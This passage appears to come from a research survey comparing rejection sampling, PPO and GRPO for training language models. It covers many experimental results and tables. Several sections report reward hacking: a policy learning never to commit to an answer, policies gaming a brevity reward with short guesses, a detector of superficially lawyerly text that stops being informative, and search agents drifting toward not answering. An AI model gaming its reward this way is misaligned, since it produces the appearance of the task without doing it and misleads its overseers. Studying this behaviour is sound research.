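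Sahoo and Shenk describe this as strategic abstention and prove that never committing to an answer is optimal under such a reward. But many answers may have been cut off by the 256-token limit on completions. The model was told to put its answer at the end, and in the training logs completions averaged 250 tokens by the second half of training. The reward formula also favoured completions longer than the limit allowed. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this possibility and say that a test with a higher limit would settle the question. About 35 answers remained, of which 66% were correct, but this sample is too small to show that the model kept its legal ability. The experiment also had only one training run.

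The case is still useful to anyone who monitors a learned reward. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect text that merely looks lawyerly, but it depended mostly on length, one of the features they were rewarding. The score rose to its maximum along with the reward and was then no longer informative. A gold model would fail in the same way if it, like the proxy, gave higher scores to longer answers.

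Beam's recipe subtracts a penalty for long answers because the reward model favoured them, but such a penalty can dominate training. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two programmed checks, one for correctness and one for brevity. When the two rewards were added together, policies learned to give short guesses, because a short answer is easier to produce than a correct one. Qwen3-4B solved 22% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 58% when brevity counted only for correct answers. Lowering the weight on brevity delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Training with a reward model has no correctness check to use as this condition, but brevity could instead count only for answers above a minimum score.

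### No common test of the three methods

None of these experiments trains policies with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, PPO and GRPO against the same learned reward, and there seems to be no gold-reward study that does. Gao and colleagues compare PPO with best-of-n, but do not fine-tune on the selected completions. The GRPO studies compare one variant with modified versions of it. *AgentArk* (2026) compares PPO and GRPO using the same learned reward, from a model that scores reasoning steps. Across eight pairs of results on mathematical and medical questions, the two methods' accuracy never differed by more than 0.7 percentage points. The study did not measure whether either method was exploiting the reward model.

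Methods cannot be compared using results from separate papers. Ono and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues both trained Pythia 1B with Dr. GRPO on the same summarisation task, and both used the same 8-billion-parameter gold model. Ono and colleagues report a final win rate of 21.0%, while Ackermann and colleagues report 62.2% with a carefully tuned KL penalty. For the same policy and task, SignCert-PO added 39 points to reach 60.0%, which is a smaller gain than the 41-point difference between the two papers and a lower win rate than Ackermann and colleagues' baseline. Choices such as the strength of the penalty, the reward model's training data and when the win rate is measured can evidently affect the win rate more than the choice of method.

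There is therefore no experimental ranking of the three methods by how badly they over-optimise. Theory offers a partial one, because a single round of best-of-n can make a completion at most $n$ times as likely, whereas PPO and GRPO have no such cap over a long run. Repeated rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning weaken the cap, since two rounds with $n = 16$ allow a factor of 256. A fair test would give all three methods the same frozen proxy, run rejection-sampling fine-tuning for several rounds, and compare gold scores at equal proxy scores. It would also report the peak and the end of each run, since a method can do well at one and badly at the other.

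## Experiments comparing rejection sampling with GRPO and PPO

Several groups have trained policies with filtering and with PPO or GRPO on the same problems, usually in mathematics and with a verifier. Some found that filtering nearly matched GRPO, and others found that it performed much worse. The two most detailed comparisons, from 2025 and 2026, disagree in this way, possibly because their set-ups differed.

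### Early comparisons

The DeepSeek team that introduced GRPO also compared it with rejection sampling on a 1.3-billion-parameter mathematics model. Two rejection-sampling runs differed only in whether the samples came from the starting model or from the current policy as training went on. Sampling from the current policy gave an advantage only later in training, and GRPO did better than both runs. However, GRPO also used a different reward. The rejection-sampling runs filtered answers with a rule, while GRPO used scores from a reward model trained on labels from that rule. GRPO's lead could therefore come from learning from wrong answers, from the graded scores or from both.

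Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared PPO with expert iteration on Llama 2 models. In each round of expert iteration, they sampled 96 solutions per question, kept the distinct correct ones and fine-tuned the pretrained model on them afresh. They used GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when the model always chose its most likely token:

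| Task and starting point | Model size | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after supervised fine-tuning | 7B | 48 | 44 |
| | 13B | 53 | 51 |
| GSM8K, pretrained model | 7B | 31 | 32 |
| | 13B | 40 | 41 |
| SVAMP, pretrained model | 7B | 58 | 44 |
| | 13B | 69 | 51 |

Expert iteration was clearly better on SVAMP, and the methods were close on GSM8K. When expert iteration drew 96 samples per question, it needed many more samples in total than PPO on GSM8K. In the runs from the pretrained model, drawing only 4 per question removed that difference and lowered accuracy by only a few points. Havrilla and colleagues conclude that neither method explored much beyond what the model could already write.

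*Echo Chamber* (2025) reports the opposite ranking for 150-million-parameter models. Expert iteration consistently did worse than PPO, although it trained on a comparable number of samples. The paper suggests that restarting from the original model each round may have slowed expert iteration. But Havrilla and colleagues found the same restarts crucial for their best results, so this explanation needs a direct test.

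### Filtering with fresh samples

Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. Their prompts came from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems ranging from Chinese high school exercises to olympiad questions. In each iteration they took 1,024 prompts, sampled four completions per prompt and checked the answers with a verifier. RAFT trained the models only on the correct completions. RAFT++ used the same completions but added PPO's probability ratios and clipping.

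They tuned the batch sizes and learning rate for every method. The scores are average percentages on three sets of mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each problem:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

On the Qwen model, RAFT++, which adds importance ratios and clipping to RAFT, scored 3.8 points higher than RAFT and 0.2 points lower than GRPO. How the trainer handled reused samples therefore mattered more than whether it trained on failed ones. On the olympiad problems, RAFT++ beat GRPO by 43.3 to 42.2. The table doesn't show how much scores varied between training runs, so GRPO's 0.2-point lead is not evidence that it is better.

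The learning curves differed more than the final scores. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the rapid loss of entropy that comes from training only on successes.

They tested this on the Llama model by raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, as VAPO does. Entropy became steadier, and RAFT++ performed better late in training. The result supports their explanation, although the higher limit also permits larger updates, which could have helped for other reasons.

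A second set of experiments on the Llama model is the basis for their claim that GRPO beats plain REINFORCE mainly by ignoring prompts on which every completion fails. REINFORCE here used rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline. Removing prompts on which all four completions failed improved it most. Removing prompts on which all four passed helped little, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing.

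One of their own results fits this claim badly. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward makes all advantages zero for prompts without a correct completion, so it should also stop REINFORCE from learning from them. Yet in their runs this change increased the KL divergence without improving the reward. The claim also cannot explain any difference between GRPO and RAFT, because RAFT learns nothing from prompts without a correct completion.

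Prompts on which every completion passes might matter more for that difference. GRPO gets no training signal from them, but RAFT still raises the probability of whichever correct solutions it sampled. These updates cancel on average, but over many small batches they can narrow the policy by chance. Xiong and colleagues did not test RAFT with these prompts removed.

### Filtering one batch of samples

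Lakshya Chaudhry's *Is it RL or Data?* (October 2026) reports a much larger gap. The task was to start from a range of integers, filter and transform them in several steps, and report one number, such as how many were left. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

The experiments used three sets of training prompts. The easy set had 100 prompts, each of which the starting model solved in at least six of eight attempts. The mixed set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard prompts. The curated set contained the 73 mixed prompts that the model solved in one to seven of eight attempts, leaving out those most likely to give GRPO unanimous groups.

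For filtering, Chaudhry sampled 192 completions per prompt from the starting model, kept all the distinct correct ones and fine-tuned on them for several passes. GRPO used eight prompts and eight fresh completions for each at every one of its 300 steps. Both methods thus used 19,200 completions on the easy and mixed sets. Filtering got the best of nine tested settings on each prompt set, whereas GRPO ran with a single recipe, taken largely from earlier work. Poor tuning of the filtered runs is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results, which are percentages of 300 test problems averaged over three seeds:

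| Training prompts | Filtering | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

The starting model scored 67.3%, so one round of filtering hardly changed its accuracy, and the gap is roughly GRPO's whole gain from training.

Chaudhry recorded the hypotheses, predictions and criterion for success before training any model. Of the comparisons between the methods, Chaudhry registered only the one on curated prompts and added the other two after seeing the test results. The registration called for equal sampling budgets, but on the curated prompts filtering had 14,016 completions and GRPO had 19,200. The extra samples probably explain little of GRPO's lead there, because its leads on the other two prompt sets, where the budgets were equal, are nearly as large.

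Chaudhry had registered a prediction that filtering on only the curated prompts would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but it scored 2.7 points below filtering on the full mixed set. Moving a model to another machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points, so curation may not have done any harm, but it did not help. Curation also made no detectable difference to GRPO, which already ignores unanimous groups. On the mixed prompts, the share of unanimous groups rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end.

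Filtering gave the policy few examples of hard problems. In the mixed set, 34% of the prompts were hard, but only 595 of the 7,961 kept completions, about 7%, came from them. GRPO sampled every prompt about equally often, and 85% of its gain on the mixed set came from the hard test problems. The GRPO model solved 58% of those, compared with 29% for the starting model and 23% to 30% for the models trained on filtered completions.

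In a later experiment, Chaudhry ran three rounds of filtering on the curated prompts, sampling from the newly trained policy in the second and third rounds. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. Fresh samples may not account for the whole gain, because this version also trained on more examples and for more steps. The gain is also only slightly larger than the variation between machines.

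Completions that reached the 4,352-token limit counted as wrong, and GRPO's policies produced longer completions than filtering's did. Even if every truncated answer from filtering had been right and every one from GRPO wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate set of harder problems, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of GRPO's completions, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those scores. In a check that Chaudhry labels exploratory, doubling the limit increased GRPO's lead with the curated prompts to 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the harder one.

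A control run shows that GRPO can raise accuracy without rewarding correct answers. Rewarding any final answer in the right format raised accuracy on randomly sampled completions from 42.5% to 60.3%. One round of filtering raised it only to between 51% and 54%, so better formatting alone could explain that gain. When the model instead chose the most likely token at each step, the format reward left accuracy at 63.7%, below the starting model. A second control run, with a random reward, lowered it to 47.7%.

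### Learning from failures

To separate the effect of failures from that of successes, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained some policies only on successes and others only on failures. They used the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a verifier and eight fresh completions per prompt. Their success-only method is close to RAFT++, since it also clips the probability ratio. These are percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where pass@256 is the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts:

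| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training on failures alone gave nearly the full gain on MATH without reducing pass@256. Training on successes alone also improved single-attempt accuracy, but with four or more attempts per problem, the policy did worse on MATH than before training. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a difference of 6.7 points there is a difference of two problems.

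To see how a model can learn from failures alone, suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the first appears in a failed completion. With one logit per token, a step of size 1 on Zhu and colleagues' loss changes the probabilities to about 50%, 38% and 11%. Most of the lost probability goes to the likelier alternative. If the first token had appeared in a successful completion, the same step would have changed the probabilities to about 69%, 23% and 9%, making the policy more concentrated. In the experiments, entropy fell rapidly with training on successes alone and stayed near its starting level with training on failures alone, while PPO and GRPO gave results in between.

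Training on failures alone works only if the model's next-best guesses are good. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics, and accuracy still declined when they trained this way for hundreds of steps. Giving successes a tenth of the weight of failures prevented the decline, and the model scored 76.6% on single attempts at MATH while keeping pass@256 at 96.7%. Samineni and colleagues found that training on failures alone worked about as well as GRPO on GSM8K but led to a score of zero on Countdown, a number game, so on some tasks a policy also needs successes to imitate.

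GRPO mainly made Chaudhry's model reliable on problems it had previously solved only occasionally. The pass@k results do not show that it taught the model to solve new ones. On 100 of the test problems, the starting model solved 98.0% at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 95.7% to 96.7% for the GRPO models and 94.0% to 96.3% for the models trained on one round of filtering. These differences are within the uncertainty of a test this small. DeepSeek's team saw a similar pattern in its 7-billion-parameter model, where GRPO made the majority answer over many attempts correct more often but did not improve pass@k.

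Pass@k can overstate a model's ability, because a wrong chain of reasoning can end in the right integer and 64 attempts offer many chances for this. The measured gain also depends on the starting model. In Havrilla and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs on GSM8K, pass@96 was 72% after four passes of supervised fine-tuning and 80% after expert iteration. But it was 76% after only two passes, so half of the apparent gain came from comparing with an overtrained model. Abdulsalam and colleagues' symbol-rewriting task also remains a counterexample, because GRPO did learn to solve new problems there.

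### Why the results differ

Fresh samples have the best experimental support as an explanation for the gap between rejection sampling and GRPO. Xiong and colleagues resampled after every iteration and found almost no gap between RAFT++ and GRPO. Chaudhry found a large gap when sampling only once and a smaller one after three rounds of sampling. DeepSeek's comparison also supports this explanation. Nobody has yet run Chaudhry's task using rejection sampling with fresh samples at every step, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 70% of the gap would disappear.

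The number of prompts may also matter. Several passes over solutions to 100 problems give a model many chances to memorise them, while repetition is rare with a pool of 860,000. On MATH, which has 7,500 training problems, Zhu and colleagues' success-only policy trailed GRPO by 2.2 points on single attempts, a gap between the other two results. This pattern is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in model, task and sampling, and the success-only policy was ahead on AIME. A proper test would vary only the number of prompts.

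It is harder to say whether training on failures explains the gap. The success-only runs by Zhu and colleagues and by Samineni and colleagues show that leaving out failures can reduce accuracy even with fresh samples. Chaudhry's experiment did not isolate this effect, because GRPO also compared completions within groups, refreshed its samples 300 times and, on the curated prompts, used a higher learning rate than filtering.

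Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of examples per prompt might narrow the gap. With a limit of 20, the easy and medium prompts in the mixed set would have supplied about 1,300 examples, and the hard prompts' share could have risen from 7% to as much as 31%. The curated set did not test this idea, since it left out 27 prompts, 20 of which were hard.

However, keeping every success cannot by itself explain why Xiong and colleagues got a different result, because each prompt then contributes in proportion to its pass rate whether the trainer samples 4 completions or 192. The difference is that fresh sampling lets a hard prompt contribute more as the policy improves, while a fixed batch keeps the starting model's pass rates throughout training.

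### What may change with a learned score

The main comparisons from 2025 and 2026 all use verifiers, and some of their findings have no direct counterpart with a reward model. Zhu and colleagues point out that with a reward model, a completion's normalised reward can change sign depending on the other completions in the batch. The same mediocre answer counts as a success among bad answers and a failure among good ones, so the "failures" a model learns from are not necessarily mistakes.

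The shortage of hard examples could disappear if the trainer keeps the highest-scoring completion for each prompt, because every prompt then contributes exactly one example. But the best of four completions for a hard prompt may be bad, and fine-tuning would still train the model to imitate it. GRPO would also skip few prompts, since a learned reward rarely gives all of a prompt's completions the same score.

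Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, made the closest comparison with a learned reward. They trained Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B to summarise posts or hold helpful and harmless conversations. They did not test GRPO, but they tested the closely related RLOO. The table gives the percentage of comparisons with a reference answer that each policy won, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
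|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 2 samples | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO beat RAFT in every pairing, by 0.8 to 9.9 points, which suggests that the completions RAFT discards are useful with learned scores too. RAFT beat PPO everywhere. On dialogue with Llama, PPO's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO and RAFT with four samples, so its result there probably reflects a bad run more than a limit of the method.

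Ahmadian and colleagues found that noisy scores hurt RAFT more than RLOO, while Dong and colleagues found RAFT more stable than PPO. These findings seem to conflict, partly because they compare RAFT with different methods and partly because the kind of error matters. Random errors that average to zero leave RLOO's average update unchanged, but they make a filter pick the wrong completion more often. In the earlier example of choosing the best-scoring of 16 completions, such errors removed about 30% of the possible gain in quality. A single hugely inflated score does more harm in RLOO and PPO, where the update grows with the score, than in a filter, which treats that completion like any other it selects.

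A strong KL penalty also hurt RAFT in Ahmadian and colleagues' runs. They subtracted the penalty from the score before ranking completions, so a stronger penalty could change which one ranked highest. Under the strong penalty, RAFT reached a lower reward than RLOO and drifted further from the reference model.

Havrilla and colleagues suggest that PPO may resist over-optimisation better than expert iteration because its clipping and KL penalty restrain the policy. They infer this because PPO did better on human preferences in earlier studies, while expert iteration did better in their own experiments, where rewards were reliable. They did not measure over-optimisation, and Ahmadian and colleagues found that RAFT had higher win rates than PPO with a learned reward. Rejection-sampling methods can also use these restraints. RAFT++ uses clipping, and Dong and colleagues added a KL penalty to the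 scores they ranked.

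## Experiments comparing PPO with GRPO on accuracy and stability

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether PPO, which uses a value model, or GRPO, which uses a group average, trains the more accurate policy. The results conflict even more on which method is stable, partly because "stable" means different things in different papers.

### Measuring stability

In most papers, calling a method unstable means that training collapsed: the reward rose, then fell sharply and did not recover. A single collapse could be bad luck, so it matters how many runs failed and how soon. Stability can also mean that runs with different random seeds end at similar scores, or that the final score changes little when a setting such as $\lambda$ changes.

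Another measure is the gap between a token's sampling and training probabilities. Training systems commonly generate completions with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two do their arithmetic differently, so they can assign a token different probabilities even with the same weights. Asynchronous training widens the gap because the generating program uses older weights while the trainer continues to update its own.

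If the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.02 and the trainer gives it 0.15, the ratio is 7.5. If the token's advantage is −1, PPO's clipped term is −7.5, because clipping has no effect when a token with a negative advantage has become more likely. That one mismatched token then weighs as much as several ordinary ones. Wei and colleagues guard against this with a mask called IcePop, which drops a token from the update, whatever its advantage, if the ratio falls outside a set range (0.5 to 5 in their runs). They apply the same mask to PPO and GRPO, so neither method gains from better handling of mismatch.

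### DeepSeek's test of λ

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a small experiment in which PPO's performance relative to GRPO depended on the setting of $\lambda$. DeepSeek's team trained DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on MATH with both methods. The model has 16 billion parameters, with 2.4 billion active per token. With $\lambda = 0.95$, which the paper calls the default in most open-source PPO implementations, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but with $\lambda = 1$ it came close.

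The value model's errors can bias the updates only at the lower $\lambda$, so the result suggests that its predictions were poor. The paper does not give the batch size or the number of seeds for this test, so it is hard to tell whether the small remaining gap at $\lambda = 1$ is more than noise.

DeepSeek's team prefers GRPO partly because PPO needs this extra tuning, but GRPO has sensitive settings too. For R1's first reinforcement learning stage, the team set the clipping parameter $\epsilon$ to 10 instead of the usual 0.2. They warn that a lower value can cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one can make training unstable.

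### Bias and noise in the gradient's direction

In November 2026, Wei and colleagues published the largest comparison so far, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They argue that neither method is better in general and that the ranking depends on how many completions go into each update.

Their argument concerns the direction of the gradient. Optimisers such as AdamW largely ignore a gradient's length, so what counts is how closely its direction matches that of the true policy gradient, $g$. Two numbers describe an estimator. Its alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and $g$. Its noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of one completion's gradient divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ completions, the expected cosine between the batch gradient and $g$ is approximately

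$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

If the average gradient has length $m$, the batch gradient's component along $g$ averages $cm$. Noise adds $\nu m^2/B$ to the batch gradient's expected squared length, so its typical length is $m\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$. Dividing the average component by this length gives the formula.

Larger batches shrink $\nu/B$ but cannot raise the cosine above $c$. PPO's value model can reduce the noise, but its errors bias the direction when $\lambda < 1$. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation has $c = 1$, because subtracting the group mean only shortens the average gradient. Here is how three estimators with invented values would compare:

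| Completions per update | PPO, heavy reliance on the value model (c = 0.7, ν = 500) | PPO, light reliance (c = 0.95, ν = 1,500) | GRPO (c = 1, ν = 4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 1,024 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 16,384 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Setting two of these cosines equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO:

$$B^* = \frac{k\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - \nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1-k}, \qquad k = \left(\frac{c_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}}\right)^2$$

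In the example, GRPO overtakes the first version of PPO at about 2,900 completions and the second at about 21,600. The crossover comes later as PPO's alignment gets closer to GRPO's, and it doesn't happen if the alignments are equal.

Long tasks should delay the crossover further. The gradient from one completion is its reward times a sum with one term per action, where an action is one token or one robot movement. Each term averages zero given everything before it, so the cross terms cancel in expectation and the expected squared length of the sum grows in proportion to the number of actions. If the reward is between 0 and 1, the variance of the gradient is therefore at most proportional to the length of the task. This upper bound applies to the simplest estimator, which has no baseline. It is a reason to expect more noise in longer tasks, but it can't be used to predict where PPO and GRPO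 cross.

### Where GRPO catches up in control tasks

Wei and colleagues first tested the argument on two simulated machines, a pendulum that the policy must swing upright and HalfCheetah, a running robot. Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions, and the policy received a single reward at the end. PPO used VAPO's rule for adapting $\lambda$ to length, with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. A larger $\alpha$ means less reliance on the value model's later predictions. GRPO omitted the division by the standard deviation. In the table, a method is ahead if its mean score over five seeds exceeds the other's by more than twice the standard error of the difference:

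| Task | Actions | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| | 25 | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| | 200 | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| | 25 | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO stays ahead |
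| | 200 | Tie from 256 | PPO stays ahead | PPO stays ahead |

The numbers are completions per update, and the largest batches tested had 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 completions for the three lengths. Longer tasks mostly moved the crossover to larger batches, as expected from the argument. The exception is HalfCheetah with $\alpha = 0.1$, where GRPO needed 4,096 completions to overtake PPO on tasks with 25 actions but matched it at 256 completions on tasks with 200. PPO with $\lambda = 1$ scored within 0.004 of PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value model was therefore useful as a baseline, but its later predictions added almost nothing.

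Because these policies are small, Wei and colleagues could measure the true gradient accurately, using about two million episodes per checkpoint. They estimated $c$ and $\nu$ at the largest batch size, and the formula predicted the cosine at smaller batch sizes with a median error of 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO always had the lower alignment after the first 500 updates, and it had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200.

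The control experiments favour PPO in one respect, because the value model was also given the reward accumulated so far in the episode. This makes the final score much easier to predict late in the episode. A value model for a mathematics problem has no such running total.

### Mathematics and terminal agents

The language-model experiments used verifiers. Qwen2.5-3B trained on 10,000 mathematics problems for 800 updates, with three seeds. Qwen3.5-4B trained for 200 updates as a terminal agent, which means it issued commands in a Linux-style shell for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests then scored the result. There was only one seed for the terminal agent. The value models started from a pretrained checkpoint and saw reference answers or the hidden tests. These are average test scores in percent:

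| Task | Completions per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal agent | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
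| | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO scores higher than GRPO with small batches. With large batches, GRPO matches the PPO versions that rely lightly on the value model, and the versions that rely heavily on it score about two points lower in mathematics at 1,024 completions per batch. But batch size matters more than the method. Increasing it from 4 to 1,024 completions raised GRPO's mathematics score by 8 points, while the best PPO version never led GRPO by more than 2.7. Every run on a task had the same number of updates, so a larger batch also meant training on more completions.

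In mathematics, results also varied most across seeds when batches were smallest. With 4 completions per update, the standard error over three seeds was 1.2 points for PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.5 for GRPO. With 1,024 or more, it was at most 0.2 for every method. For the terminal agent, the standard errors come only from testing the same trained model repeatedly, so even PPO's 5.9-point lead at 512 completions could be partly due to a lucky training run.

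PPO's lead with small batches may also have a simpler cause than gradient noise, which is that PPO trained on more tasks. GRPO drew 16 completions per terminal task and PPO drew one. With 128 completions per update, GRPO made 1,600 task draws over the whole run, 8 per update, while PPO made 25,600 from a pool of 14,101 tasks. GRPO reached 25,600 draws only with 2,048 completions per update, the batch size at which it caught up with PPO. Wei and colleagues checked that their group size was close to the best for the gradient's direction in mathematics and the control tasks, but that check covers single updates and would not detect the benefit of training on more tasks over a long run.

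They also trained a value model without the reference answers. At the last token of a completion, it explained 53% of the variance in rewards, compared with 97% for the value model given the answers. The two policies' average scores on the five mathematics benchmarks differed by at most 0.3 points. This comparison used $\alpha = 1.5$, where the later predictions have relatively little influence, so the value model's accuracy might matter more in settings where those predictions have a large influence.

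### When the value model is worth its computation

Training PPO's value model takes computation, so PPO and GRPO runs with the same batch size do not necessarily use the same amount. Wei and colleagues estimated the hours each run needs on H100 graphics processors. For terminal agents, PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 128 completions per update took 91 hours and scored 33.8%, while GRPO needed 512 completions and 342 hours to score 32.9%. With 2,048 completions, the two methods' scores were level, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less computation than PPO. In mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 completions had the highest average score and used less computation than any run with a larger batch.

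The estimates leave out pretraining the value model, which took about 50 hours for terminal agents and served all the PPO runs. Adding all of that time to the 128-completion run would bring its total to 141 hours, still less than half of GRPO's 342. The estimates also leave out time on the ordinary processors that run the agent's commands. That time grows with the number of completions, so including it would favour small batches, where PPO does better.

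Wei and colleagues used one starting model per language task and did not vary the size of the value model. They measured gradients only on the control tasks, where every update used fresh samples. In language-model training, reusing samples, averaging over tokens and using AdamW all weaken the link between gradient direction and progress.

### Search agents

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found GRPO to be the least stable method. They trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for an exact match to the known answer. GRPO's training score often collapsed, while PPO and REINFORCE converged. Yet GRPO's reported accuracy was higher than PPO's:

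| Method | Accuracy, 7B | Accuracy, 3B | Searches per question, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 43.7 | 32.8 | 1.35 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 31.5 | 1.44 |
| PPO | 42.2 | 29.7 | 1.97 |

The team saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so the GRPO scores presumably come from before a collapse. A user who can stop training before a collapse might therefore prefer GRPO despite its instability. GRPO also needed fewer searches, since the 7-billion-parameter PPO policy made about two searches even for questions that one could answer.

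Xu and colleagues blame GRPO's collapses on noise in the group average, and say that REINFORCE avoids this by using no baseline. But according to their appendix, their REINFORCE runs also used five completions per prompt to estimate a baseline. The cause is more likely something specific to GRPO, such as dividing by the standard deviation, though they did not test this. Another possible cause is sampling mismatch, because they generated completions with a separate program, vLLM, and describe no correction for the mismatch.

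Their PPO runs also collapsed when the reward or the prompt changed. With partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one, the policy gradually stopped answering. They explain that not answering received the same zero reward as a wrong answer. This explains why the policy wasn't penalised for not answering, but not why it drifted towards doing so, since trying to answer could only increase the reward. Subtracting 0.1 for not answering and 0.1 for not searching prevented the collapse and raised accuracy from 39.1% to 42.9%. In another set of PPO runs, they prompted the model to reason before every search or answer, and the policies eventually filled their completions with repeated, often empty, reasoning sections. The finding that PPO is more stable therefore applies only to one reward and one style of prompt.

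### Multilingual tool use

*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which GRPO was more stable than PPO. The task was to turn a request into a call to a software tool without translating the user's words. For instance, a Spanish order for "pan sin gluten" must not reach the tool as "gluten-free bread". The reward combined fixed rules about the call's structure with a language model's judgement of whether each value was in the right language.

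After comparable amounts of training on Spanish requests, GRPO got 51.5% of tool calls completely right on one test set and PPO got 48.4%. On a second set, with mostly unfamiliar tools, the figures were 42.7% for GRPO and 37.8% for PPO. The dataset had only 832 examples for training and testing combined, so a three-point difference amounts to at most 25 examples.

The results are less clear when Chauhan and colleagues compare each method's best checkpoint. GRPO leads PPO on fully correct calls in two tables, by 66.9% to 58.4% and by 55.3% to 45.4%, but PPO leads in a third, by 58.4% to 55.3%. GRPO leads on using the right language in all three, by 1.4 to 8.6 points.

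GRPO was more stable than PPO when Chauhan and colleagues changed the reward. They tripled it on the tokens that spell out values, since those tokens determine the language. GRPO's share of fully correct calls went from 55.3% to 55.9%, while PPO's fell from 45.4% to 25.9%. They suggest that PPO did worse because it rescales advantages over a whole batch of unrelated prompts. If so, the cause is the rescaling, which PPO can do without, rather than the value model.

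### A learned reward for each step

*AgentArk* is the only one of these comparisons that used a fitted reward model. It found almost no difference in accuracy, with PPO slightly ahead in six of the eight pairs of results. The paper attributes this to PPO's value model in one appendix, but in another it reports that GRPO reached the higher accuracy, which the published figures contradict.

That second appendix also gives a formula for PPO's advantage, which is the same as GRPO's and contains no value model. If the code follows the formula, the experiment compared two nearly identical methods, so the near-tie is unsurprising.

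### A value model for whole completions

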